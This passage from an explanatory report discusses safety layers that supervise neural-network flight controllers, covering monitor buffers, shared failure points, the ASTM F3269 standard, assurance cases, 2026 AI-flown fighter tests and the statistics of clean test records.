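The obvious remedy is to restrict the layer to gentler manoeuvres than the monitor allows. Hobbs and colleagues require this but don't specify the size of the buffer. In an invented example, an aircraft flies at 200 m/s and the monitor trips at 4 g, at which a level turn has a radius of about 1,050 m. Limiting the layer to 3.5 g increases the radius to 1,220 m, so the layer has to start a head-on turn about 160 m earlier.

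Sensor noise may call for a larger buffer. Suppose the load readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 g, and the monitor checks 50 independent readings a second. In a steady 3.5 g turn, a false reading above 4 g would end the test after about three seconds on average. At 3 g, the average time to a false reading would rise to about 19 hours, but the turn would widen to a radius of 1,440 m. The monitor could instead wait for several high readings in a row, but this would delay its response to a real danger.

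Engineers can look for these conflicts in simulation. Molnar and colleagues tested their collision avoidance layer with a learned policy on a detailed model of the VISTA, in a simulator that also monitored the aircraft's limits on angle of attack, sideslip, load factor, speed and control-surface movement. A useful test would start such simulations close to those limits, with realistic noise, and count how often an avoidance manoeuvre causes a trip.

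Several protections together are also less reliable than they appear if one fault can disable more than one of them. Suppose the safety layer fails in one conflict in 1,000 and the pilot misses one in 100. If these failures are independent, both protections fail in one conflict in 100,000. If a shared fault also disables both in one conflict in 10,000, they both fail in 11 conflicts in 100,000. Improving either protection alone would hardly reduce that rate.

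The Have Leash design has at least two shared points of failure. The network, the layer, the monitor and the pilot's instruments all receive the same position reports, although the pilot can also look outside. The pilot's request to take control goes through the envelope monitor, so a fault there could block both the automatic trip and the pilot's takeover. The analysis includes this danger and a requirement that the monitor hand control to the pilot if it develops a fault. The requirement works only for faults that the monitor can detect or that leave its switch working.

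A test flight provides no evidence about the safety layer if the safety pilot takes over before the layer would have intervened. In an earlier programme, Have Raider, the collision avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, and the pilot kept the aircraft apart. Have Leash would let its layer act, and some test points would use a scripted controller instead of the neural network so that the team could trigger the layer on purpose.

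### What ASTM F3269 asks for

A hazard analysis is specific to one aircraft, but ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), known as F3269, sets out a general design for safety layers. F3269 is an industry standard, not a law, but a manufacturer can use it to organise the evidence it presents to an aviation authority.

The standard applies to any "complex function", meaning one that has not gone through the accepted methods for assuring aircraft software and hardware. A learned policy is one example, and a cheap commercial component with no development records is another. Four assured components surround it:

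- An *input manager* checks sensor data before the other components use it.
- A *safety monitor* decides whether the complex function is misbehaving or taking the aircraft towards an unsafe state.
- One or more *recovery functions* provide the backup manoeuvres.
- A *switch* determines whose command reaches the aircraft.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the standard, which they helped revise. The safety layer's four components must meet the assurance level that the function they supervise would need. If an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, the layer therefore needs the highest level. Adding a layer moves the work to components that should be easier to check, but it doesn't reduce the required rigour.

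The layer must also cover every condition in which the policy will fly, with a monitor that can detect the problem and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Suppose a policy can fly a drone at up to 30 m/s, but the monitor's tables stop at 25 m/s and engineers have shown that the braking manoeuvre works in winds of up to 10 m/s. The layer covers the drone only within those two limits. The designer can extend the tables and test the manoeuvre in stronger winds, or forbid flight outside the limits. If the tables still stop at 25 m/s, the highest permitted speed has to be somewhat below that, because a gust can push the drone faster.

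The standard counts any violation of the predefined limits as a failure of the whole system, however good the policy is. Its first edition, from 2017, also warned that the complex function may not be performing properly if the recovery function has to act repeatedly in one mission, which fits the evidence on training.

When ASTM developed the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. That statement does not cover rules adopted since. Europe already had a "specific category", in which the operator assesses the risk of a particular mission and the requirements for the drone's development and maintenance depend on the result. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that a safety layer could support such an assessment by enforcing limits on area, altitude, speed or flight time.

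### Arguing from the layer to the aircraft

An assurance case is an argument that a system is safe. It starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence, such as a proof, a review or a test result. Cofer's taxiing demonstration used an assurance case with the 2017 edition of F3269.

Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, built an assurance case for a layer of the Have Leash type. They wanted to know whether it could satisfy MIL-HDBK-516C, the criteria that the US military uses to decide whether an aircraft is fit to fly. The usual reasoning is

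$$C_v \wedge V_v \;\therefore\; V_p$$

Here $C_v$ stands for the verified properties of the controller, $V_v$ for those of the vehicle and $V_p$ for the safety properties that follow. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\therefore$ means "therefore". Engineers cannot establish $C_v$ for a large neural network, so the paper replaces the argument with

$$C'_v \wedge R_v \wedge V'_v \;\therefore\; V_p$$

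where $R_v$ stands for the verified properties of the safety layer, and $C'_v$ and $V'_v$ are shorter lists for the controller and vehicle. The network still has to meet some requirements. In Have Leash, for example, it must stay synchronised with the layer and output a default value if it develops a fault. But nobody has to prove that it flies well.

The central claim is that every command the layer outputs keeps the aircraft within its safety rules for as long as the network and layer remain in control. The argument applies the step-by-step induction from the proof for recoverable states to the barrier conditions.

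Most of the effort goes into showing that the barriers are right for the real aircraft. For some of the claims, the table lists the evidence the paper requires and earlier examples where the claim was false.

| Claim | Evidence | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model of the vehicle is good enough | Analysis and more detailed simulation | A quadrotor has to tilt before it can brake, and crosses the limit |
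| The delays are known | Documented rates and delays | Braking starts half a second late |
| The aircraft follows commands closely enough | Simulation results | An F-16 briefly exceeds its load limit |
| One command can satisfy all the barriers | Mathematical analysis | A drone is trapped between a fence and a helicopter |

The last claim is the hardest to establish for an aircraft that must obey both a geofence and minimum separation. The assurance case would have to either prove that the layer always has a command available that satisfies both rules, or rank the rules and make a weaker claim about the lower-ranked one.

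Rowanhill and colleagues reviewed sections 14 and 15 of the military handbook and found two criteria that a complex network could not practically meet by the usual methods. Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying every function of the system, and they found no limitation in using the new argument to meet it. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards. The argument satisfies this criterion only for hazards that the layer's rules prevent, so a layer that enforces separation and a geofence gives no assurance that the network won't stall the aircraft.

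The complete argument needs more than 50 pieces of evidence. Eleven are proofs or other mathematical analyses, and many of the rest concern requirements, simulation inputs and expert review. The list also includes five sets of simulation results and one item for performance analysis and testing. With so much evidence required, the premise that the layer is simple seems optimistic. But most of the evidence should remain valid when the network is retrained.

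The paper specifies the evidence a project would have to collect and does not certify an aircraft. It leaves component faults to the handbook's standard methods, and the team did not have time to analyse other relevant parts of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6, on systems and control. An assurance case can also be persuasive but wrong. Expert reviewers may share the designers' mistaken assumptions, such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly correct a false activation of MCAS. Rowanhill and colleagues recommend updating the argument whenever someone finds a flaw.

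### AI-flown fighters in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two American programmes reported flights in which AI controlled a full-size fighter. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent flew the X-62A VISTA through 27 intercepts over eight flights. The agent used an onboard infrared sensor to find a real T-38 jet, whereas earlier tests had used simulated target data. D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that the flights took place in April but that the Air Force and Lockheed Martin did not announce them until 4 August.

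Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports for the Air Force that a parallel programme on the same aircraft, HAVE HOLIDAYS, dealt more directly with safety by testing "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Kohler does not explain how the rules work, which limits they cover, how often they intervened or whether they were active during the intercepts.

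Lockheed Martin's announcement does not mention a safety layer, how many intercepts the agent attempted, how close the two aircraft came or how often a pilot took over. The flights are good evidence that an AI agent can fly an intercept using a real sensor. But they provide no public evidence about a veto, because an outsider cannot tell whether the agent ever proposed an action that a layer had to block.

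The second programme, VENOM, has converted ordinary F-16s so that AI agents can fly them. The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) reports that the programme received six aircraft, the last in April 2025. The Air Force Materiel Command's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* reports that flights began in June 2026 and that an agent first controlled an aircraft in the air in July. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent. DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency that runs VENOM with the Air Force, says the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch.

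More is public about the planned tests of VENOM's limits. King wrote in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* (2025) that engineers would use an F-16 flight simulator to confirm that the autonomy could not exceed its limits, whatever commands it received. The aim was to prevent commands that could harm the aircraft or the pilot. These limits resemble the envelope monitor in Have Leash more than a geofence or a separation rule. The 2026 announcements from DARPA and the Air Force give no results from those tests and describe no geofence or separation layer.

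Some of this information may be secret for good reasons, since the aircraft are testing combat systems. Outsiders could still judge the safety layers without learning tactics if they knew how many commands the layers changed, how many times the aircraft's own limits ended a test, and how many times the pilot took over and why.

### How much a clean test record shows

Suppose a layer has an unknown probability $p$ of failing in each test, and the tests are independent. The probability that it passes all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for $p$:

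$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The result approximates the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

The VISTA geofence tests had 14 test points. Even if we count all of them as clean, the results are compatible with a layer that fails almost one time in five. The layer's proof and simulations give good reasons to expect much better reliability, but the flights alone are too few to show it.

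The 14 points were also not fully independent. They came from five flights of one aircraft within two weeks, so points on the same flight shared weather, sensor calibration and software version. In the extreme case, where all the points on a flight would pass or fail together, there were effectively only five independent tests, and the bound rises to 45 per cent.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. The aircraft never crossed the fence or the altitude limits, but it briefly exceeded its load limits. If F3269's strict definition applied to those limits, this would count as a failure, and a single failure in 14 tests would raise the bound to about 30 per cent.

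Showing that a drone breaks a rule less than once in a million hours of ordinary flying would take three million hours without a breach. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying eight hours a day, would need more than ten years to reach that total. Hobbs et al. and Rowanhill et al. both write that conventional verification could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing, but the study they cite was about self-driving cars and measured testing in miles.

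Deliberately triggering the layer is much more efficient. If the policy proposes a breach once in 1,000 hours, the layer may fail in one such case in 1,000 and still meet the target of one breach in a million hours. Showing that takes 3,000 interventions without a failure. A team could produce these in a few months of flights with a scripted controller that keeps heading for the fence. The calculation assumes that the provoked cases are as difficult and as varied as the real ones. The allowed failure rate also depends on how often the policy proposes a breach. If the policy relies on the layer and proposes one every minute, the layer could fail only once in 60 million cases, which no flight programme could demonstrate.

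Engineers learn more from test flights if they measure how closely the aircraft's behaviour matches the layer's predictions, instead of recording only a pass or a failure. Suppose two drones each make 14 approaches to a fence with a 5 m allowance for error, and neither crosses it. The first stops within half a metre of the predicted point every time, while the second overshoots that point by 3 to 4.8 m. A pass-or-fail record would not show that the second has almost no allowance left for a stronger wind or a heavier load.
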